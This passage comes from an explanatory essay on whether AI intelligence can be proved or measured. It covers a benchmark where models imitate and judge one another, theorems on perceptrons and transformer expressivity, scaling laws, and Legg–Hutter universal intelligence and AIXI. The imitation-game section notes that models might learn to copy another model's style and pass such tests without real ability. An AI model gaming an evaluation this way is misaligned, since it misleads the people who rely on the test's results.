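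| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% | 9 |

The two rankings differ only by two swaps between neighbours, although the imitation games use no fixed questions. The pairwise comparisons gave a much less consistent order than the averages. With no allowance for error, A ≥ B and B ≥ C implied A ≥ C in just under 60% of cases.

Some of the comparisons also measure a model's habits as a judge. GPT-5.4 caught Claude Opus 4.6 in 39 of 40 games but recognised another copy of itself in only 7 of 39, because it called almost everyone an impostor. Its average accuracy was therefore only about 58%. With an allowance of 0.1, Opus ranks at least as high as GPT-5.4, even though Opus almost never fooled GPT-5.4.

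Good judges did better in longer games. Opus detected Gemini's imitation in 40% of games with one question and in 90% of games with three or more. Letting Gemini question a copy of Opus beforehand made its imitation much more convincing. For some other pairs, this preparation made the imitation less convincing, apparently because the imitator exaggerated what it had just seen.

Mitropolsky argues that this kind of Turing test cannot leak as benchmarks do. If future models learn from published games, they will become better judges as well as better imitators, and the test will get harder. But a model could learn to copy another model's phrasing without becoming better at mathematics or programming.

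The transcripts give some reason to worry about this. The judges asked about identity, style or similar matters in 88.5% of the conversations, and about mathematics, science, code or facts in 62.6%. Their questions were still far more substantial than those of human judges, who used logic or mathematics in only 3% of conversations in recent Turing tests.

Mitropolsky and colleagues then told the judges to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one question that tested ability. Opus, which had caught the much weaker Qwen3 32B in 24 of 25 games, now caught it in only 7 of 25. That rose to 15 of 25 when the instructions also asked for difficult questions. Much of the difference Opus had detected between the two models was in their writing style, and it often failed to ask questions that would have exposed the difference in ability.

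## What theorems say about perceptrons and transformers

Mitropolsky and colleagues could rank nine language models only because developers had already trained them. Some questions about an AI design can be answered before anyone trains it, because they are as exact as asking how many comparisons heapsort makes. These include whether any settings would let a network compute a given function and how many examples a learner needs.

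### The perceptron and its convergence theorem

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. The simplest kind, a single-layer perceptron with one output, multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds the results. It outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ.

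The perceptron learns its weights from examples with known answers. If it outputs 0 when the answer is 1, the learning rule adds each input to that input's weight and lowers the threshold by 1. If it outputs 1 when the answer is 0, the rule does the opposite. The rule changes nothing after a correct output.

The perceptron convergence theorem, which a University of Washington course timeline dates to 1962, applies to any finite set of examples that some choice of weights and threshold classifies correctly. The perceptron's learning rule makes only a limited number of mistakes before it finds such a choice, whatever order the examples come in.

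In the proof, we treat the threshold as one more weight, on an extra input that is always 1, and reverse the sign of every example whose answer is 0. Each mistake then adds the misclassified example to the list of weights, w. Suppose a list of weights w*, of length 1, gives every example a sum of at least γ, and no example is longer than R.

- Each mistake increases the overlap between w and w* (their dot product) by at least γ. After k mistakes, w is therefore at least kγ long.
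- The rule adds an example only when w gives it a sum of zero or less, so the squared length of w grows by at most R² each time. After k mistakes, w is at most R√k long.

Both can be true only if kγ ≤ R√k, so k is at most (R/γ)².

For the function AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, this limit is 51 mistakes. If the weights and threshold start at zero and the examples repeat in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the rule makes 10 mistakes and settles on 2x₁ + x₂ > 2. As with heapsort's worst case, the guaranteed limit is higher than the count in a typical run.

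### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A perceptron that computed it would have to satisfy four conditions.

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition makes θ zero or more, so 2θ is at least θ, and w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. But the last condition requires that w₁ + w₂ not be greater than θ. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so more data or longer training cannot help, and anyone can know this without building the machine.

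Three threshold units in two layers can compute XOR. In the first layer, one unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is 1, and the other outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. The unit in the second layer subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is greater than 0.5.

### Parity and connectedness

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a machine stronger than the plain perceptron. Its output unit weighs the results of many detectors, each of which can compute any function of the pixels it examines in a black-and-white picture. The machine's order is the largest number of pixels that any one detector examines, which is 1 for a plain perceptron.

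Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron needs order n to find the parity of a picture with n pixels, that is, whether the number of black pixels is odd. Exclusive-or is the case with two pixels.

To see why, suppose that no detector examines more than k of a picture's n pixels, and average the output unit's sum over all rearrangements of the picture. The average is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of black pixels, because any function of k pixels is a weighted sum of products of at most k of them, and the average of a product of j pixels is proportional to m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1). For parity, this polynomial must be above the threshold when m is odd but not when m is even. It therefore has to cross the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k must be at least n. In a picture of 1,000 pixels, at least one detector would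 have to examine all 1,000, and that detector could work out the parity without the rest of the machine.

A picture is connected if its black area is in one piece. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Perceptron's Fall*, the order required to detect connectedness also grows with the size of the picture. Minsky and Papert also considered machines whose detectors each examine only a small neighbourhood. A version of the four conditions for exclusive-or applies to these machines too.

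Four figures can be made from three long horizontal lines, one above another, by adding a short vertical bar at each end that joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If the two bars go in different directions, the figure is connected. If they go in the same direction, one line is left on its own. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends, so the output unit's sum is a constant plus a score for the left bar and a score for the right bar. The two connected figures together include each possible bar once at each end, and so do the two disconnected figures, so the sums for each pair add up to the same total. To classify all four figures correctly, the perceptron would have to produce sums above the threshold for both connected figures and sums at or below it for both disconnected ones. This is impossible because the connected pair would then have a larger total.

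### How readers stretched the theorems

These proofs cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights and limited detectors. They don't cover multilayer networks in general, and the three units above compute exclusive-or. According to a university course chapter, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, people took the result that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or to mean that no neural network can, and the result about connectedness to mean that neural networks are useless for vision.

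In 1969 nobody knew an efficient way to train networks with several layers. This gave the readers one good reason for pessimism, though it was not a theorem. The University of Washington's timeline dates backpropagation, which became the standard method, to 1986.

Historians disagree about how much damage the misreading did. The course chapter calls it "the most consequential misinterpretation in the history of AI", while KubeDojo considers the usual story "too sharp" in saying that one proof about exclusive-or ended the funding and killed the field. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, works through the book's mathematics and quotes Minsky's 1994 remark that it was "often cited but never read".

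### How many examples a learner needs

The convergence theorem is about the examples a perceptron trains on, but users care about new ones. Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, traces the basic guarantee to the paper in which Leslie Valiant founded computational learning theory. It applies to any learner that picks a rule from a finite set and fits all its training examples, provided that the set includes the correct rule. The guarantee holds if the number of examples, m, satisfies

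m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | The set of rules, or hypotheses, that the learner can choose from |
| \|H\| | The number of rules in H |
| ln | The natural logarithm |
| ε | The highest acceptable error rate on new examples |
| δ | The acceptable chance that the learner picks a rule with a higher error rate |

Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit this form to Blumer and colleagues (1987) and give the proof. A bad rule is one that is wrong on more than a share ε of new examples. It fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m training examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

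Suppose a learner chooses among 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million, and its user wants a 99% chance that the error rate is at most 1%. Then ln|H| is 13.86, ln(1/δ) is 4.61, and m must be at least 18.47/0.01, or 1,847 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 examples, while halving the allowed error rate, ε, doubles the total.

If someone had fixed the rule before seeing any data, |H| would be 1, and 461 examples would be enough. The learner needs more because it chooses its rule after seeing the examples, and among a million rules, a bad one may fit them by luck. With |H| = 1 and δ = 0.05, the same calculation gives the limit of about 3/n on the error rate of a program that has passed n random tests.

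Often no rule in the set fits perfectly. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) include a version for this case, in which the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/2m). In the example above, keeping that gap to one percentage point would take about 96,000 examples.

The bound is useless for a large language model. LLaMa-3.1-405B's parameters take up 6.5 trillion bits, so they have 2 to the power of 6.5 trillion possible settings. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives a sufficient sample of about 450 trillion examples, while Meta trained the model on roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The theorem doesn't show that a learner with fewer examples will fail. Large networks do generalise from far less data, and the bound cannot explain why.

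The guarantee also assumes that training examples and future ones come independently from the same source, a condition that IISc's *PAC Learning* lists. A spam filter trained on last year's spam has no guarantee against spammers who have since changed their methods. Nobody can prove the assumption from the program's text, because it concerns the data the program will receive.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

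Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of a text as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small network then processes the result. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. A longer text requires more computation in each layer, but the number of layers stays the same.

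Theorists compare this design with circuits of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. AC⁰ is defined the same way, but without majority gates.

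In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that anything a transformer can compute in one pass is in TC⁰, assuming that the number of bits in its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the usual kind of argument. One builds a small circuit for each part of a layer, using majority gates to calculate the averages, and then joins the circuits. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed.

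If the internal numbers have a fixed number of bits, one pass can do even less and solves only problems in AC⁰. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ does not contain parity, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof. For circuits of any fixed depth, the number of gates needed to compute parity eventually exceeds every power of the input length. It follows, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that no fixed-precision transformer can find the parity of arbitrarily long inputs in one pass, however its developers train it.

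TC⁰ contains parity because its majority gates can count, and transformers whose precision grows with input length can also compute parity. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), nobody yet knows whether a single layer is enough.

The limits depend little on other details of the design. In *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), David Chiang extended the TC⁰ result to much higher precision than anyone would use in practice. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that if a transformer's input includes extra blank positions and the model is large enough, what it can compute with a fixed number of layers depends only on whether its precision is fixed or grows.

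Showing that a problem lies outside TC⁰ is much harder. A standard candidate is finding where each of five cups ends up after n given rearrangements. A person can do this by tracking the cups one move at a time. Most theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do it for every n, but they have no proof. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it remains open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps limited by some power of the input length). *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes strong lower bounds for TC⁰ as a central open problem.

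AI's recent successes in mathematics haven't changed this. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a list of theoretical results an OpenAI model had produced by October, contains no separation of TC⁰ from a larger class. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result is about circuits that add and multiply, which could be much weaker than circuits of logic gates. He wrote that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

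Merrill and Sabharwal concluded that any design as parallel as the transformer will probably have similar limits. Transformers are in TC⁰ because they do so much work in parallel, which also makes them practical to train on a massive scale.

### What written steps add

Most modern language models can write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token becomes part of the input to the model's next pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect what theorists have proved about the effect of these steps, for models whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length n.

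| Number of written tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

The middle rows use a simplified form of attention that averages over only the highest-scoring positions. With about n steps, a transformer can follow the five cups by writing down where each cup is after every move. This example appears in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024).

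Theorists show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, but the tokens it generates can record every move the machine makes and every symbol the machine writes. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all past moves to get the position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

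The one-pass theorem covers only one pass, and the models people now use for hard problems make thousands. Concluding from the theorem that language models cannot follow a long shuffle would repeat the mistake that readers of *Perceptrons* made.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The negative results apply to every possible choice of weights, so they hold for trained models too.

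### Theorems and measured accuracy

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) test both kinds of result. They define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that circuits of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that if someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, such as filler, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, because the model has only one more pass before it answers.

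The theorem lets people judge several designs before running them. He and colleagues apply it to Jev, a model released in September 2026 that answers in a single pass, and to models that produce a whole text at once and revise it in a fixed number of rounds. On a task with a low ceiling, neither kind of model can do well on long inputs, however it is trained. For tasks such as sorting messages into categories, the ceiling may be 100%, and a chain of thought would then waste time.

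He and colleagues' main task uses 60 of the 120 ways to rearrange five items, those that an even number of swaps can produce. The model gets a list of rearrangements and has to name the combined result. A random guess is right one time in 60, or 1.67%, and they take this as the ceiling on accuracy for long lists. That ceiling must rest on an unproved conjecture, because an unconditional proof would show that TC⁰ leaves out a problem solvable in polynomial time, which no one has proved.

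He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the combined result so far after every item in a list. With this chain of intermediate results, the models were right every time on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Models trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer, also fell to chance without their chains.

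Models that never wrote a chain could follow a list for a while and then lost track.

| Layers | Items followed correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

The theorem predicts that a model with any fixed number of layers will fail on long enough lists, but it doesn't predict the length at which each will fail. A developer whose users never need more than 50 steps would learn from the experiment, not the theorem, that eight layers might be enough.

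He and his colleagues tried two other tasks with 60 possible results. One is like turning a dial with 60 positions, where only the total number of turns matters. The other combines a five-position dial with the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron. These are the results for four-layer models on lists of 128 items, without a chain.

| Task | Ceiling | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60-position dial | 100% | 100% |
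| Small dial and tetrahedron | 100% | 25% |
| Rearranging five items | 1.67%, if the conjecture holds | 1.67% |

A fixed-depth circuit exists for the tetrahedron, but training did not find it. The models learned the part of the task that needs only counting and guessed the rest. Training also failed when He and colleagues had models write only every kth result. All of those models stayed at chance, although one pass can combine a small, fixed number of rearrangements.

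Larger models fell further short of what the theorems allow. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the five-item task in words. With its full chain, the largest answered correctly 62% of the time on lists of 4 items and 29% on lists of 8, and no model exceeded 7.5% on longer ones. Without their chains, all the models scored 3% or less.

This last result is weak evidence for the theory, though He and colleagues count it as a success. The models did equally badly without a chain on the two tasks with a ceiling of 100%, so something other than the theoretical limit must explain at least those failures. The ceiling also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and the lists had at most 16 items.

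Nobody knows the ceiling for school and competition mathematics, so researchers have to measure by experiment how much a chain of thought contributes. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain. Once the models had written the argument, they apparently needed a readable sentence that gave the answer, but didn't need the argument to stay in order.

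### Scaling laws

None of these theorems predicts how good a large language model will be, which a company wants to know before paying for months of training. Developers forecast this with scaling laws. They train many small models and measure each one's loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. They then fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build.

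Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known example in 2022. From more than 400 training runs, they estimated that a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, has a loss of

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

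The formula resembles those for heapsort but is justified differently. Suchenek derived heapsort's worst case from the algorithm, so his formula holds even for lists that nobody has sorted. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the general shape of their curve partly on theoretical grounds, but took all five numbers from measurements. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data from a graph in the paper and found that a different curve fitted it better. They estimated the remaining loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two curves give similar losses for Chinchilla but differ more for much larger models, for which nobody had measurements.

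Forecasts of this kind can still be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Predicting particular abilities was harder. The hindsight neglect test checks whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend and got nearly every question right.

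## Universal intelligence and other attempts at a precise definition

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss because loss is an exact quantity. Proving that a design will be intelligent likewise requires an exact definition of intelligence, because a proof has to end in a precise statement, such as "heapsort makes at most 37,902,797 comparisons on a million items". The value of the proof also depends on the definition. If intelligence were defined as the ability to sort a list, someone could validly prove that heapsort is intelligent.

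Turing avoided having to define intelligence by comparing machines with people. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define it precisely. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what the definitions had in common. They settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

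### Building the formula

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and may change its guess.

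The agent, written π, can be any rule for choosing an action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.

The next term, V(π, μ), is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment. The total depends on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads 90 to 36, and the second overtakes it only after turn 640. Legg and Hutter didn't want their measure to depend on the choice of cut-off, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V then always lies between 0 and 1.

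Legg and Hutter include every such environment that a program could simulate. There are infinitely many, so the environments can't all have the same weight. To choose the weights, they use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone taking an intelligence test may have to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. People answer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. If simple environments count for more, an agent that reasons this way should do well on average.

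Legg and Hutter measure an environment's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Munro's proof about heapsort relied on the same idea. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

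An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by the environment's weight and added up over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Legg and Hutter argue that the formula ranks simple agents as one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, because it can only play chess, and describing chess takes a fairly long program. A basic learner, which records how much reward followed each action and usually repeats the best one, can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

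That learner fails in a game that rewards an action only if it differs from the previous one, because the learner keeps no record of its previous action. A learner with a longer memory does better. In another game, set on a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but climbing and then sliding down earns more than five times as much as resting for two turns, so an agent that plans two turns ahead will climb.

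Legg and Hutter gave informal reasons for these rankings, not proofs. They acknowledged that it is usually difficult to establish by theory which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

### AIXI

Hutter had already defined the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in, and gives each possible environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After every observation, it increases the weights of the environments that made the observation likely and reduces the others. It then considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the weighted environments.

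AIXI provably has the highest Υ, but the theorem is rather easy to prove. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a general version of it "not surprising", because the measure and the agent use the same weighted average. Other results took more work. Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions become accurate with experience. He also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For many restricted classes of environment, including standard problems of prediction and classification, he proved that an agent like AIXI eventually performs as well as one that knew the environment from the start.

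AIXI is still not necessarily the best choice for a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by such an agent, because it would have to learn about roads and traffic from scratch. Google's self-driving system, which started with that knowledge, would drive far better but do worse at almost everything else.

Nobody can build AIXI, because its weights depend on K and no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, someone could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, calculates K for each, and prints the first whose K is at least m bits. The second program needs only the code for K, a few extra instructions and the number m, which takes about log₂ m bits. If m is large enough, the whole program is shorter than m bits. But it prints a string that no program shorter than m bits can print,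 which is a contradiction. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were computable, working out AIXI's expected rewards would be hopelessly slow.

Ordinary programs can still come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with a table that stores what AIXI would do in every possible situation during its first k steps. If k is large enough, rewards after step k hardly affect the score. The table exists mathematically, but nobody knows how to fill it in. It closely resembles Block's table of Aunt Bertha's replies, and Block thought a machine using his table had the intelligence of a toaster. Υ depends only on what an agent does, so by this definition the table is almost as intelligent as an agent can be.

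### A change of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or *reference machine*, used to run it. Legg and Hutter thought this hardly mattered. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a translator, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to any K. For reasonable machines, the translator is short.

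But K is an exponent in the formula, so nine extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2⁹, or 512, even though they make little difference to the length of a long program.

Suppose there are only two environments, chess and the game that rewards alternating between two actions. A chess program has an expected reward of 0.9 in chess and 0.1 in the alternating game, and a simple learner has the reverse. On machine A, describing chess takes 12 bits and describing the alternating game takes 4. (Real programs would be much longer.) Machine B has a built-in command for chess, written 000. If a program starts with 1, machine B runs the rest of it exactly as machine A would, so every other environment takes one more bit to describe than on machine A.

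| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for chess | 12 bits | 3 bits |
| Weight of chess | 1/4,096 | 1/8 |
| Shortest program for the alternating game | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Weight of the alternating game | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Chess program's Υ | 0.006 | 0.116 |
| Learner's Υ | 0.056 | 0.041 |

The learner scores almost nine times as high as the chess program on machine A but only about a third as high on machine B, though neither agent has changed. Both machines can run every program, and the definition gives no reason to prefer A. Including all the other environments doesn't solve the problem, because someone designing a machine can make the programs for those environments long enough to reduce their total weight to any desired level.

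In 2013 Legg and Joel Veness turned the formula into an approximate test by running agents in environments described by random programs in a very small programming language. They had to choose the language, and the scores depend on that choice.

### Leike and Hutter's results

Leike and Hutter show how far the choice of reference machine can distort the measure. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and any other leads to "hell", where it is 0 forever. They construct a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. If AIXI, built with a different reference machine, happens to start with the wrong action, it ranks among the least intelligent agents by this measure.

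Leike and Hutter also keep the measure the same and change the machine inside AIXI. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, they construct an environment that acts like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent conforms, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. They give AIXI a machine that assigns about 99% of the weight to this environment. AIXI then estimates that deviating would earn at most about 0.0099, since there is a 99% chance of getting nothing and no reward can exceed 1. If AIXI expects more than 0.01 from conforming, it conforms.

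AIXI also never corrects its mistake. As long as it follows the prescribed behaviour, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, so no observation can change the 99%. If the prescribed behaviour is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half right on average.

An agent that only watches a sequence and predicts the next bit doesn't have this problem. Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, because the agent sees the true bits whatever it believes, whereas an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it tries.

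AIXI's Pareto optimality turned out to mean very little. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that waits until they first choose different actions, then gives one of them full reward forever and the other none. So no agent can do at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Leike and Hutter, who had proved many of the original results himself, concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that no objective, non-trivial optimality result for it remains.

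Nobody has found a definition of "natural" that would let us answer this objection by allowing only natural reference machines. One proposal requires that the machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator. This could still allow the machine in the 99% example, which needs a translator of only 7 bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is also fairly short if the prescribed behaviour is simple. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine.

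Other researchers changed the agent instead, by making it explore more. Before Leike and Hutter's paper, Tor Lattimore had described an agent whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. AIXI has no such guarantee. To get it, an agent must sometimes try actions that it expects to reduce its reward drastically. In 2020 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved, under an assumption about the environment, that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment will eventually destroy or disable itself, because it has to keep trying everything.

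The proofs about sorting also depend on a model of a machine, but much less. Moving heapsort to a different ordinary computer may make it several times faster or slower, but its running time still grows as n log n. Changing the reference machine can take an agent from nearly the highest possible universal intelligence score to nearly the lowest. Leike and Hutter's results show that a theorem about universal intelligence is incomplete unless it specifies the machine. They don't show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary machine, because Leike and Hutter deliberately chose perverse ones.

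### Wang, Chollet and Hendrycks

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition AIXI has no intelligence because it has unlimited computing power, and heapsort has none because it already contains all the knowledge it needs to sort any list. Wang requires a system to have a fixed capacity, to accept new tasks at any time and to cope with tasks its designers did not foresee. Someone could check much of this from a system's design before running it. But Wang deliberately separates intelligence from skill, so a proof that a system meets his conditions wouldn't establish that it can do anything useful.

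François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure multiplies the skill a system reaches by how far the task differs from what it has seen, then divides by the sum of its built-in knowledge and its experience. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to master chess. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many, so a human player of equal strength would count as far more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, gives equal scores to agents that earn equal rewards, however much preparation they had beforehand.

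Chollet defined his quantities with the same theory of shortest programs, so they depend on a reference machine and no program can calculate them exactly. For practical use he made ARC, a test of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of one set using a great deal of computing power. Chollet and his colleagues have since published harder versions.

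*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities worth 10 points each and scores two OpenAI models, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
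| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The equal weights are a choice, like the reference machine. If storing memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would score about 32 instead of 57. But no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities. One agent can easily do at least as well as another on every item in a list of ten and better on some, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can do this across all computable environments.

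Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is the only one of these that can be used to score a real system today. But it is the least suitable for guaranteeing anything about a system before it runs, because the scores come from running a finished model on test questions.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people doubt that any definition could make general intelligence provable, and they often cite two theorems. One is the "no free lunch" theorem for machine learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996. According to this theorem, all learners are equally accurate on examples they haven't seen when accuracy is averaged over all possible tasks of a certain kind, with every task equally likely.

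A small case shows why. A learner has to label eight inputs as 0 or 1, and has seen the right labels for six of them. The other two can have four possible pairs of labels. Whatever the learner predicts, these are the results for the prediction 0, 0:

| True labels | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 |

The average is 1 out of 2, as it is for any other prediction, so a learner that follows the pattern in the first six labels does no better than one that predicts the opposite.

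The no free lunch theorem depends on treating all labellings as equally likely. Nearly all labellings of a long list have no pattern, so there is nothing to learn from the examples. If tasks with patterns are more common, some learners are better than others. Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to Υ. It also doesn't apply to the sample-size guarantee for a learner that chooses among a million rules, because that guarantee assumes the right rule is one of the million. The theorem rules out a proof that a program can learn anything from a few examples, but not a proof that a particular program learns well when its tasks have a stated kind of structure.

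### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program it might receive, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly.

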